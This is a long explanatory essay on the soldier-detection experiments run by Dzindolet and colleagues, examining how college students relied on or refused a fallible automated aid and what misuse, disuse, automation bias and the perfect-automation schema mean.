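# How People Trust an Automated Aid After Seeing It Make Errors: The Soldier-Detection Experiments

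## The soldier-detection task and the terms needed to read it

From 1999, psychologists at Cameron University in Oklahoma, Appalachian State University in North Carolina and the US Army Research Laboratory ran a series of experiments on how people use a machine's advice when the machine is sometimes wrong. College students looked at photographs of open country and said whether there was a camouflaged soldier in them. An automated aid also gave its own answer. The experimenters wanted to know whether students would rely on the aid when it was more accurate than they were and disregard it when it was less accurate, but the students often did neither. Those who had seen the aid make errors tended to distrust it even when it outperformed them, and a short explanation of why it might err restored their reliance on it, whether or not it was more accurate than they were.

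### Friendly fire and combat identification

The Army's interest in this problem goes back to the 1991 Gulf War. Friendly fire accounted for about 24 percent of American deaths in Operation Desert Storm, according to *Combat Identification Systems* (2001), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO took the figure from *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, and remarked that the rate looked very high compared with those of earlier wars. The trade publication Army Technology gives consistent counts, with 35 servicemen killed by their own side, out of 148 battle deaths, and another 72 wounded. In 61 percent of the incidents, ground forces fired on other ground forces. The causes of such incidents include failures of command, navigation errors, and gunners mistaking friends for enemies.

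The Pentagon responded in part with equipment. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes two systems that let a soldier "interrogate" a possible target with a microwave or laser signal. A returned signal identified the target as a friend, but if nothing came back, the soldier knew only that the target was unknown and still had to decide whether to shoot. According to GAO, the Army had committed $132.4 million to one such project, the Battlefield Combat Identification System, by the end of fiscal year 2000. It hoped eventually to buy 16,414 units.

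This money would do little good if gunners ignored the device, and it might do harm if they obeyed it without looking. There was some reason to worry that they would ignore it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), an Army Research Laboratory report, mentions interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The report does not give the number of soldiers or name the systems, so this is little more than an anecdote. But it explains why a laboratory concerned with weapons would take an interest in experiments in which undergraduates looked at slides.

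The laboratory aid, however, indicated whether anyone was there, whereas a combat identification system shows a gunner whose side a target is on. The laboratory aid also always gave a definite answer. The experiments are therefore relevant to how people treat a fallible aid in general, but only loosely to how a tank crew would treat the battlefield system.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

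The terms "misuse", meaning overreliance on automation, and "disuse", meaning its neglect or underutilization, come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that these often occur because nobody considered how rare the dangerous event was when setting the alarm. Suppose that a danger arises once in a thousand checks and that the alarm goes off wrongly once in a hundred. The operator will then hear about ten false alarms for every true one, even though the device is right 99 percent of the time.

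Dzindolet and colleagues defined too much and too little reliance on an aid by comparison with a rational decision maker, who relies on the aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would have led to a better result. Applying these definitions requires knowing how often the person errs alone and how often the aid errs. For example, if a student working alone is wrong on 40 of 200 slides, an aid that is wrong on 20 of the 200 is superior, and a student who refuses it is disusing it. An aid that is wrong on 60 is inferior, and a student who adopts its answers is misusing it.

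These definitions depend only on results. A student who doesn't know either error count and turns down a superior aid on a reasonable guess still counts as disusing it. Disuse is therefore not necessarily irrational, although the term is easy to read that way.

*Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. This distinction comes from an older model in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller completely and still not switch it on, because there is no time or it is more trouble than it is worth. In the soldier-detection experiments, trust is usually what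 a participant marks on a rating scale, and reliance is what the participant does with the aid's answers.

In one of the early experiments, students had to choose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or on the aid's, and then write down why. Some who chose their own answers gave a reason unrelated to the aid's quality. One explained that any reward ought to depend on "how well I did or didn't do." This student may have thought the aid was excellent. An observer who saw only the choice would have attributed it to distrust and recommended a fix that could not have worked, such as a more accurate aid.

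The last term is calibration, which Lee and See define as the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who gives nearly the same rating to an aid that is right 60 percent of the time and to one that is right 90 percent of the time has poor resolution. For the soldier-detection experiments, the useful test of calibration is whether participants trust the better aids more than the worse ones. This matters because an intervention that raises trust in every aid equally will correct some disuse but also cause some misuse.

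### What researchers expected after a failure

B. M. Muir, one of the first people to write about trust in automation, based her account on research on trust between people. As Dzindolet and colleagues summarise it, people should find automation trustworthy if it is predictable and dependable and inspires faith that it will behave as expected in situations they have not yet met. Her account implied that trust would drop rapidly after a failure and recover only slowly as the system went on working without mistakes.

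J. D. Lee and Neville Moray tested some of these ideas in the early 1990s with a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it on automatic, and could easily switch at any time. One subsystem failed periodically. At the end of each session, participants answered questions about their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

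Some participants were inclined to manual control and others to automation. They mostly kept whichever they had chosen for a subsystem for the rest of the session, and they rarely switched to manual control after the subsystem failed. Dzindolet and colleagues call this inconsistent with Muir's hypotheses, from which one might expect people to take manual control after a failure.

That seems to me too strong a reading only if the prediction was about what people feel; about what they do, it is fair.

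The finding is about how people allocated tasks, which is a behaviour, rather than about trust, the attitude Muir's prediction concerned. Trust could have fallen sharply without people changing the settings. The design also gave people little reason to switch, since the faulty subsystem failed under both manual and automatic control.

Participants' use of the automation in the plant also depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own, and this result had more influence on later work. Dzindolet and colleagues based their account of reliance on this comparison. In their account, people can think well of an aid and still turn it down if they think even better of themselves. Photographs with and without soldiers are suited to studying this comparison because every photograph has a right answer, so the experimenter can count both the person's errors and the aid's.

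### One trial

A session consisted of about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half contained one soldier, in varying degrees of camouflage, and the rest contained only landscape. Some soldiers were easy to spot and others very hard.

In the version where the aid answers first, a trial goes like this:

1. A slide appears on the computer screen for about three quarters of a second.
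2. The aid gives its verdict. The word "present" with a red circle means that it has judged a soldier to be probably there; the word "absent" with a green circle means that it has judged the opposite.
3. The next screen asks whether the soldier was in the slide. The participant can take as long as he or she likes.
4. The participant rates his or her confidence in that answer on a five-point scale, from "highly confident" to "not at all confident".

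Participants have unlimited time in the third step, but the photograph is gone, so they must rely on their memory of a brief view. The experimenters also told participants that reporting a soldier who was not there and missing one who was were equally serious errors. On a battlefield they would seldom be equally serious, but the instruction gives everyone the same goal and makes a simple count of errors meaningful.

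The experimenters told participants that the aid, a computer routine called the "contrast detector", rapidly scanned the photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. In the experiment where the aid answered first, they also disclosed its accuracy, which was 60, 75 or 90 percent depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. In another experiment, they said only that the aid was not perfect. They explained roughly how the routine worked but not what in a photograph might mislead it, and that omission was central to later experiments in the series.

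The participants were students, and none of them faced any danger. Dzindolet tested 91 students with 226 slides, and Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) report three further experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University. The 2001 framework recommends tests in more combat-like conditions and predicts that disuse will be the larger problem in battle, where people have a strong motive to make the effort themselves.

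### Answering before the participant, or after

When the aid answers first, its verdict can shape the participant's own, and the experimenter can look for its influence over the whole run of slides. Dzindolet and colleagues did this by splitting the slides into those on which the aid was wrong and those on which it was right:

misuse = P(participant errs | aid errs)

disuse = P(participant errs | aid is correct)

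The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid is wrong on 50 slides and right on 150, and that a student makes 15 errors in each set. Misuse is then 15/50, or 0.30, and disuse is 15/150, or 0.10. Although the number of errors is the same in both sets, the student was three times as likely to make an error when the aid was wrong.

The researchers based their error rate on signal detection theory rather than a simple count of errors. The theory separates how well a person tells two states apart from how readily the person says "present". A curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the person's threshold for saying "present" changes. The error rate is 1 minus the area under this curve, so it is 0 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

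A student who ignored the aid would still make some errors on both sets of slides, and these measures would count them as misuse and disuse. If the student's errors were unrelated to the aid's, the two figures would be about equal, so a gap between them suggests that the aid influenced the student. The gap could still mislead if the aid failed mostly on the harder photographs, where students also make more errors. Dzindolet's experiment included students who worked without an aid, which gives some idea of how people perform without advice.

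The second procedure was designed to stop participants from adopting the aid's verdict just to save effort. Reading a verdict off the screen is easier than searching one's memory of a photograph, so a participant may adopt it without having formed any opinion of the aid. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had named this shortcut "automation bias". The experimenters therefore withheld the aid's verdict until the participant had answered and rated his or her confidence. The participant could then compare the two answers on each slide.

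The experimenters therefore measured reliance at the end of the session. After the 200 slides, some participants learned how many errors they and the aid had made. All participants then had to choose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with each correct decision earning them $0.50 in cafeteria coupons. Both choices took the same effort, so participants could not have chosen the aid to save themselves work.

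This procedure yields a much clearer decision, but only one per person, compared with some 200 answers from the first procedure. It can also detect only one kind of mistake at a time, which is disuse when the aid is superior and misuse when it is inferior. The stakes were also low. A student who was right on 80 percent of the slides could expect $4.00 from ten trials, and an aid that was right on 90 percent would have brought in $4.50. Refusing the better aid therefore cost such a student an average of fifty cents toward lunch, which some people might knowingly give up to have their own work counted.

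The order of the answers still made a large difference. Students who saw the aid's answer first were more likely to accept it when it was wrong than to reject it when it was right. Most of those who saw it after giving their own answer chose not to be scored on the aid's answers, even when they knew the aid had done far better than they had.

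## 1999 to 2002: students refused a better aid that answered after them

In 1999 M. Moes and three colleagues presented a poster about college students who had just finished 200 trials with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. When they had to choose between its decisions and their own, 67 percent chose their own.

Dzindolet and colleagues got a more lopsided result around the same time with the Fort Sill photographs. Of the students who learned at the end that the contrast detector had far outperformed them, 81 percent still wanted the reward to depend on their own answers. Beck and others reported the figure as 83 percent in 2000.

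These students had both error counts in front of them when they chose, so they could not plead ignorance of the aid's accuracy.

Some of these students are easy to count twice because the same results appear in several places. The 81 percent comes from a manuscript that Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe submitted to the journal *Human Factors* in 1999. The same four people published a paper there in March 2002 that also compared human and automated aids on the same kind of task, and it is almost certainly the finished version. The students behind the 81 percent are therefore among the nearly 275 whom Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) tested. Moes's students seem to be a separate sample, since Dzindolet and colleagues count that work and the manuscript's second and third experiments as three studies in which disuse prevailed. Beck's 83 percent may or may not come from new students, so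 there are two independent samples and perhaps a third.

### What a fifty-cent loss can show

At $0.50 a trial, a student who made 40 errors in 200 trials and refused an aid that made 20 earned an average of $4.00 instead of $4.50. Some of the experiments gave extra course credit instead of coupons.

If the student's errors and the aid's errors are unrelated, the aid's answers would earn more than the student's in about 62 percent of ten-trial draws, the same in about 21 percent, and less in about 17 percent. More than a third of students in this position would therefore lose no money by refusing an aid that was twice as good.

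Weaker students had somewhat more to lose. If the aid made half as many errors as the student, a student with 60 errors would give up 75 cents. A student who guessed on every slide would make about 100 errors to the aid's 50 and would give up $1.25, which is close to the largest average loss possible with these coupons at that ratio.

These sums are too small to show how strongly the students preferred their own answers. Someone who gives up fifty cents to have his own work counted might switch for five dollars, and Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three studies varied the consequences. But small stakes do not explain why four out of five students kept their own answers. If the students hadn't cared about fifty cents and had no other preference, they would have split about evenly. With so little money at stake, even a weak preference could affect the choice, but the choice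 doesn't show whether that preference had anything to do with trust.

Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse. This seems to conflict with their prediction that soldiers in combat, with far more at stake, will rely less on their aids. The two predictions can both be right, because the students chose how to be paid after they had finished the work. Trying harder could no longer earn them anything, so a larger prize could only have encouraged them to compare the two records more carefully. A gunner who has not yet decided whether to fire can still respond to high stakes by looking harder at the target and ignoring the device. A coupon experiment with bigger prizes would therefore provide little evidence about how a gunner would behave, even if it came out as the researchers predicted.

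### Perceived utility

Dzindolet and colleagues explained the refusals by how students judged the aid's ability against their own, the same comparison that had mattered in the pasteurization plant. They called the result the aid's perceived utility. A person who overestimates this utility may misuse the aid, and one who underestimates it may disuse the aid.

Their account is verbal, but a line of algebra makes it easier to see what it implies. Let A be the aid's actual accuracy and S the student's. Let a be the amount by which the student overrates the aid, and s the amount by which the student overrates himself or herself. Then:

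perceived utility = (A + a) − (S + s)

The student should favour the aid when this is above zero. If the aid is right on 90 percent of slides and the student on 80 percent, the aid has a real lead of 0.10, and the student will turn it down only if s exceeds a by more than 0.10. Overrating oneself by 15 points, underrating the aid by 15 points, or a mixture of the two would be enough.

Improving an aid may therefore have no effect on whether people use it. Suppose a student believes she is right 85 percent of the time. Raising the aid's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent gives her no reason to rely on it, even if she notices the improvement, because she still thinks she is more accurate on her own.

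Dzindolet and colleagues used this point to explain a disagreement in earlier research. Riley had found that people relied more on automation when it was more reliable, as had Moray, Inagaki and Itoh. But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found no such difference in a flight simulation. Their participants performed two tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. The automation was right 87.5 percent of the time for one group and 56.25 percent for another, and both groups relied on it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues argued that reliability affects reliance only when it leads operators to rate the automation above themselves.

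That is possible, but workload seems to explain these results at least as well as perceived utility does. In the same flight simulation, the overreliance did not appear when participants had only the monitoring to do. People who are busy with two other tasks may leave the third to a machine without thinking particularly well of it. Elsewhere in their framework, Dzindolet and colleagues include workload among the factors that push people toward automation.

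### High hopes for the machine

The framework includes two biases that distort the comparison, one of which concerns the aid. In an experiment from the 1999 manuscript, half of the participants learned that they would receive the contrast detector's decisions during the task, and the other half that they would receive the previous participant's. Both groups were told that their aid was not perfect. Before starting, the participants estimated how many errors it would make in the 200 trials.

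| Aid | Average number of errors expected in 200 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | 14.19 | about 93 percent |
| Previous participant | 46.17 | about 77 percent |

The students expected the detector to be wrong on about one slide in fourteen, and a fellow student to be wrong on a little less than one in four. Guessing would be wrong on about half. The students had no experience of either aid, so these estimates reflect their general beliefs about computers and other students.

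Dzindolet and colleagues call this a bias toward automation, and they added a footnote to distinguish it from Mosier and Skitka's similarly named "automation bias". They also observe that earlier researchers, including Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry in 1973, had reported the reverse, that people tended to start with negative expectations of automation.

The participants who made the estimates expected to see the aid's decision before giving their own answer, whereas the students in the coupon experiments saw it afterwards. These were therefore probably different students, so the estimates can only suggest what the students who refused the aid expected when they began.

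A student who expects the detector to be right 93 percent of the time should favour it unless he or she expects to do better. If perceived utility explains the later refusals, then the students must have come to think less of the aid over the 200 slides, or must have thought very highly of their own performance.

### High opinions of oneself

The second bias is self-serving. Social psychologists had found that people exaggerate their contribution to a group's work, expect to finish more tasks in a given time than they can, and are overconfident in negotiations. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred that people would also overestimate their ability to find soldiers in photographs, which was a reasonable guess but was based on research into quite different activities.

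The procedure left plenty of room for such a bias. If their errors are unrelated, the student with 40 errors and the aid with 20 will disagree on about 52 of the 200 slides. The aid will be right in about 36 of these disagreements and the student in about 16. Without feedback, the student can't tell who was right, because the photograph is gone by the time the aid disagrees.

A student who settles every disagreement in his own favour will finish the session believing that the aid made 52 errors, and will have noticed none of his own 40. In the equation, overrating himself both raises s and lowers a, because he blames the aid for errors that were his own. Probably few students were that stubborn, but one who settled most disagreements this way would still badly overcount the aid's errors and undercount his own.

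Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, provide some support from outside the soldier-detection group. Their participants used five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could also look at the predictions of a statistical equation that classified 77 percent of the jurors correctly. In all three experiments, participants seldom looked at the predictions, performed worse than the equation, and were highly overconfident.

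This makes it more plausible that overconfidence contributes to disuse. But participants who never looked at the equation's judgments may not have known how useful they were, whereas the Cameron students saw the detector's answer on every slide and rejected it at the end. Overconfidence more easily explains why someone doesn't consult an aid than why someone refuses it after reading that it made half as many errors.

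### What feedback changed

If misjudgment causes the refusals, accurate information should prevent them. A student who accepts both error counts no longer misjudges their own accuracy or the aid's, so a and s fall to zero, leaving only the aid's real advantage.

Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce tried this in 2000 with the same procedure. Some students received feedback on the detector's superior performance after each trial, some at the end of the 200 trials, and some at both times. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the feedback reduced disuse, as the theory predicts. They also describe disuse in the coupon experiments as widespread and hard to reduce.

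Of the students who had received feedback showing that the aid was far better, 81 percent still refused it. Even if every student without feedback had refused the aid, the feedback could have lowered the refusal rate by no more than 19 percentage points in that experiment. Feedback after each trial may work better than two totals at the end, because it corrects the student's impression of each disagreement while the student still remembers the slide clearly. But it also reveals every error the aid makes, which could do as much harm as good for a person who expected hardly any errors.

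The students who refused the aid after seeing the totals are hard for the perceived utility account to explain. They might have disbelieved the numbers or thought that their own performance had been unlucky. Otherwise, they knew that the aid was better and kept their own answers anyway. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) allowed for this last possibility by distinguishing people who misjudge the two options from people who knowingly choose the worse one. The group took up this distinction in its later experiments.

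### The reasons students gave

After choosing, students had to justify their choice in writing. In one experiment, only 23 percent explained their disuse by saying they trusted the automated aid less than they trusted themselves. These students described perceived utility in their own words, which is the most direct evidence for the theory in these studies.

Among students who had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did, 71 percent justified relying on themselves by saying that they would earn no more by relying on the aid. They were right. Because neither option had an advantage, their choice did not meet the definition of disuse, and their answers are not evidence that people refuse better aids.

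Dzindolet and colleagues asked why these students would prefer their own answers when they had nothing to gain either way. They suggested that self-reliance gave the students an illusion of control, drawing on Ellen Langer's finding that people often behave illogically to preserve one. The illusion would have to be fairly weak here, because all the answers were already in and the student was only deciding which set would count. More simply, the students may have treated their own answers as the default and wanted a reason to give them up, which they didn't have when the aid was no better. Both explanations fit what the students wrote. The second could also explain some of the refusals when the aid was better, if fifty cents did not seem like enough reason to switch.

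Other students thought it only fair, or felt a moral obligation, to be paid for their own work. This reason was much more common when the aid was another person. Of the 55 students with human aids, 24 (43.64 percent) gave it, compared with 9 of the 54 students (16.67 percent) with automated aids. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Being paid for a previous student's correct answers could easily feel like taking credit for that student's work, and apparently fewer people felt this way about a computer routine.

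These percentages have different bases, so they cannot be added up to divide the refusals among distrust, indifference and principle. Students also may not have known or disclosed their real motives. They wrote their reasons after choosing, and a student who had just read that the detector made far fewer errors might have been embarrassed to write that he still trusted himself more, but not to appeal to fairness. The 23 percent may therefore understate distrust. Even so, the answers make it difficult to treat every refusal as a judgment of the aid, and they suggest that some students would have turned down a perfect one.

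### The perfect automation schema

In the *Human Factors* experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were generally biased toward relying on themselves. They were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, although they spoke more favourably of the automated ones. The moral objections make this more surprising, because if students were more reluctant to profit from another person's answers, one would expect them to refuse human aids more often.

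To explain this discrepancy, the researchers assumed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a general expectation that automation performs almost without error. This explains why students began with such a high opinion of the detector. It also suggests why they could turn against it, since an error contradicts what they expect of a machine but not what they expect of a person.

The estimates participants made before the task illustrate the idea. Suppose an aid makes 20 errors in 200 trials. If the aid is another student, that is about 26 fewer errors than participants expected, so they should be pleasantly surprised. If it is the contrast detector, that is about 6 more than they expected, so they should be disappointed.

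The schema can explain why people would refuse the detector more often only if it includes both a high initial expectation and an excessive reaction when the aid fails to meet it. Disappointment alone would not be enough, because participants who simply corrected their expectations would believe that both aids make 20 errors and have no reason to prefer the human one. If they corrected them only partway, they would still think better of the detector. The detector's errors must therefore lower people's opinion of it by more than the errors deserve, until it falls below their opinion of a person with an equal record. The estimates of 14.19 and 46.17 support the high initial expectation, but the excessive reaction is an inference from the pattern of refusals.

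The researchers introduced the schema to explain a result they already had, so it is a hypothesis for later experiments to test. The evidence for the theory of perceived utility has a similar limitation. The 2002 paper presents its experiments as an examination of that theory and cites the 2001 framework for it, but the framework had already used results from the 1999 manuscript to support the theory. If the manuscript and the 2002 paper describe the same experiments, as seems very likely, those experiments cannot also independently confirm it. Later work has not settled whether the schema is correct, and Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, describe the more recent evidence as contradicting the earlier findings.

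## 2001 to 2003: students followed the aid when it answered first

The students who refused a better aid had all answered before they saw the aid's answer. When the aid answered first, its mistakes led students to make mistakes too. Dzindolet showed 91 students 226 slides each. Some worked alone, while the others had a contrast detector that was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Students with an aid erred on 27 percent of the slides where it was wrong and 13 percent of the slides where it was right. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and it appeared at all three accuracy levels.

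Students in the 60 percent group knew that the detector would be wrong on two slides in five. They had probably also noticed some of its errors, since some of the soldiers were easy to spot. Its wrong answers still influenced them. So knowing that the aid made errors can't by itself explain why students refused it in the coupon experiments.

### How much the aid influenced the answers

Dzindolet called the first rate misuse and the second disuse. A student who copied every one of the aid's verdicts would score 100 percent on misuse and 0 percent on disuse, so the 27 percent misuse rate is far below what blind obedience would produce.

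A simple model gives a rough idea of how far students relied on the aid. Suppose the aid's verdict settles the answer on a share r of the slides, and the student errs on a share e of the rest. Then:

misuse = r + (1 − r)e

disuse = (1 − r)e

Subtracting the second line from the first gives r = 0.14. The aid determined the answer on about one slide in seven, and students erred on about 15 percent of the others. So the 13 percent that Dzindolet called disuse may be largely mistakes by students who could not make out the soldier, rather than decisions to reject good advice.

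The results are approximate because this model treats the published error rates as simple proportions of slides, when they come from the area under a signal detection curve. The model also assumes that the slides the aid failed on were no harder than the rest.

### More misuse per slide, but often fewer errors

An aid that is right 90 percent of the time gives a student few opportunities to follow it into error. Applying the two pooled rates to a session of 200 slides gives these numbers of errors:

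| Aid's accuracy | Student's errors where the aid was wrong | Student's errors where the aid was right | Student's total | Total from copying the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 20 |
| 75 percent | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 60 percent | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 | 80 |

With the best aid, students would make more than four times as many errors on slides where it was right (disuse) as on slides where it was wrong (misuse). Misuse errors outnumber disuse errors only if the aid is wrong on more than about 32 percent of the slides. The finding that misuse was more common than disuse therefore holds for error rates in all three groups, but probably holds for error counts only in the group with the worst aid.

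The last two columns raise a more serious difficulty, because a student who makes 29 errors with an aid that makes 20 has disused it, as Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse in their framework. Copying the aid would have avoided nine errors. The experiment can therefore show a higher rate of misuse on the conditional measure and still contain a good deal of disuse in the group with the best aid.

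These counts apply the pooled rates to every group, but the groups were small and their rates may have differed somewhat. The published test has 65 degrees of freedom, which would fit about 68 students divided among three aids and another 23 or so working alone.

### What the same student would have done alone

Measuring the harm done by an aid's bad advice requires knowing how people would have done on the same cases without it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases, but some of those mammograms may have been so ambiguous that the physicians would have misread them anyway. The article also describes a study of electrocardiograms in which physicians given wrong advice were far less accurate than when unaided, which is much better evidence that the advice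 misled them.

The aid might fail mainly on the difficult photographs. For example, suppose a student who never looks at the aid views 200 slides, half of them easy and half hard. She errs on 5 percent of the easy slides and 25 percent of the hard ones. The aid is wrong on 20 slides, 18 of them hard. She will err on about 23 percent of the slides where the aid is wrong and 14 percent of those where it is right. These rates are close to the published result, even though the aid did not influence her.

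If the experimenters scattered the aid's errors over the slides at random, this problem should largely disappear. A comparison of how the students who worked alone did on the same two sets of slides could also show whether one set was harder. The 27 and 13 percent figures aren't corrected for any such difference.

*Automation* compared how people handled identical events with and without an automated aid. It attributed at least some errors, namely failures to respond to an event, to the presence of the aid. When the aid made no error, people who had it did modestly better than people who didn't. The net effect of an aid therefore depends on both how often it errs and how readily people follow it.

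### An aid that could be trusted on only one answer

An aid's two verdicts may not be equally reliable. For example, a detector's "absent" verdicts might always be right, while only 67 percent of its "present" verdicts are.

If half the slides contained a soldier, such an aid would report "present" on about 150 of 200 slides and be wrong on 50 of those 150, for an overall accuracy of 75 percent.

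A student who accepted every "absent" and ignored every "present" would never do worse than when working alone, because the aid's "absent" verdicts were always right. But the student would have to know which verdict was reliable, and that would be hard to learn from brief glimpses of photographs. The Army's identification systems have a similar asymmetry, since only a returned signal is conclusive.

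All of this aid's errors would occur on empty slides, which would make the two conditional rates harder to interpret, because a student who was quick to report soldiers would also err on many empty slides, with or without an aid. If students without the aid did better, that would be stronger evidence of harm than a gap between the two rates.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* argues that a person working interactively with a fallible algorithm can easily do worse than they would alone, even if the algorithm on its own would have beaten them. Dzindolet and colleagues recount a related 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, in which the alarm threshold that worked best for an aid alone did not work best for the aid and its operator together. If a designer makes an aid report every possible soldier, the operator has to sort out the false alarms, and an operator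 who accepts too many of them loses the benefit of an aid that never misses a soldier.

Batka, Beadles and Dzindolet used an aid that was never wrong. Students could not make an error by following it, so only one of the two conditional error rates can be calculated. Every mistake must count as disuse, even when a student has a vivid but false memory of an empty field and can't know that the aid is perfect. Such an experiment can show how much a person loses by not copying the aid, but not whether the person is generally too ready or too reluctant to rely on it.

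### Why accuracy made so little difference

Some of what the conditional measure counts as misuse is sensible. Imagine a student who is 70 percent sure that a photograph was empty when the aid says "present". If the aid is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated to hers, the odds that there was a soldier are:

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 3.9

She should change her mind, because there is now about a 79 percent chance of a soldier. If the aid were only 60 percent accurate, the chance would be 39 percent, and she should stay with "absent". As a rule, the student should adopt the aid's answer when the aid's accuracy exceeds her confidence in her own.

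A student who followed this rule perfectly would still err more often on slides where the aid was wrong, so the gap between the two error rates is not in itself a sign of poor judgment. But the gap should grow with the aid's accuracy, because students should defer to a better aid more often. Dzindolet and colleagues found no sign that students relied more on the more accurate aids, which is a better reason than the gap to criticise the students' reliance. However, with about 23 students in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

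The students heard the accuracy figure near the beginning and got no running feedback. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that accuracy might have mattered more if students had got feedback after every trial. A number announced once is easy to forget over 226 slides, and students could not check it because the photograph had disappeared by the time the aid answered.

In the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, groups overrelied on the automation when its accuracy stayed constant. Other groups, for whom the accuracy alternated between 56.25 and 87.5 percent every ten minutes, relied on it appropriately. Singh and colleagues conjectured that the fluctuations had lowered people's trust and made them more watchful. If they were right, people may respond more to a change in an aid's performance than to errors at a steady rate. This may help explain why students followed the contrast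 detector, since its accuracy was fixed for each group.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired M16A2 rifles fitted with an identification system that was right 100 or 60 percent of the time. The system's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they engaged but had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. This does not necessarily contradict the finding on accuracy, because a more accurate device gives better advice and will change the number of mistakes even if soldiers rely on both devices equally. The result shows that accuracy matters to the outcome on a firing range, but not whether the soldiers adjusted their reliance.

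### Whether the order of the answers was responsible

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast with the coupon experiments to automation bias, since students can save effort by adopting the aid's verdict only if they see it before they answer. They rightly call this evidence indirect, because it comes from comparing separate studies rather than varying the order within one experiment.

They also cite a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives on the screen than pilots without the aid's recommendation. This fits automation bias well, because the pilots could have kept looking but didn't. In the soldier task, the photograph disappeared before the verdict came up, so by then a student could save only the effort of recalling the picture and weighing the memory. A student who expected help might also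 have looked less carefully in the first place.

Looking less carefully is closer to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group, which is also part of the researchers' framework. Loafing should increase errors on all the slides, whereas copying the aid should increase them where it is wrong and reduce them where it is right. Dzindolet and colleagues also expect people to loaf more when they consider their partner better than themselves, so students with the 90 percent aid should have loafed most. Comparing each group with the unaided students could help separate the two explanations, although both might apply.

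Alberdi (2009) objects more generally to treating complacency as the natural explanation for such errors. How people use a computer's help depends on the case, their own skill and the design of the aid. A student who accepts the detector's answer only when she has no idea what she saw is making a reasonable decision, even though it will sometimes lead her to a wrong answer.

More importantly, the students were also making a different kind of decision, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the order of answers. When the aid answered first, they could use its help on the slides they doubted and keep their own answers on the rest. At the end of the coupon experiments, they had to choose all of their own answers or all of the aid's. A student could consistently take advice on one slide in seven and still refuse to rely on the aid for the whole set. Money was also at stake in that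 final choice, and students may have liked being paid for their own work.

Beck and colleagues use the term "recognition error" for a person's failure to notice that they can choose between relying on the automation and doing without it. Such errors could only have affected the slide-by-slide decisions. A student clicking through 226 slides might fall into the habit of answering as the aid did without thinking of this as a choice, whereas the coupon question made both options explicit.

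An experiment could separate these influences by varying the order and the kind of decision independently. Some students would see the aid's answer first, and others would see it after giving their own, with a chance to revise. Both groups would then choose whose answers should count for the reward. If order matters, students who see the aid's answer first should follow it more on individual slides. If they still refuse the aid at the end as often as the others do, the all-or-nothing choice must explain the refusals better than the order does.

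Replacing the detector with a fellow student would test whether it matters that the aid is automated. Dzindolet and colleagues say in a footnote that they would expect people to use a human aid's answers as a shortcut in the same way. *Automation* describes automation bias as unique to automated settings, but its evidence comes from comparing people who had an automated aid with people who had none. A human adviser who spoke first might have caused the same errors.

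## 2003: seeing errors made students distrust even reliable aids

In the coupon experiments, researchers inferred what students thought of the aid from whose answers they chose to be paid for. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked about trust directly. In three studies, Cameron University students searched the Fort Sill slides for soldiers with the help of an automated aid. They at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. Studies 1 and 2 examined how high the students' initial opinion of the aid was and what lowered it, and Study 3 examined the effect of the explanation.

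The paper's abstract gives the direction of this change but not its size, so "distrust" could mean two things. A student may rate the aid as untrustworthy, or may only trust it less than its record justifies. A middling rating of a very good aid would be distrust in Lee and See's sense, although the student might not call it that.

### Trust before any experience

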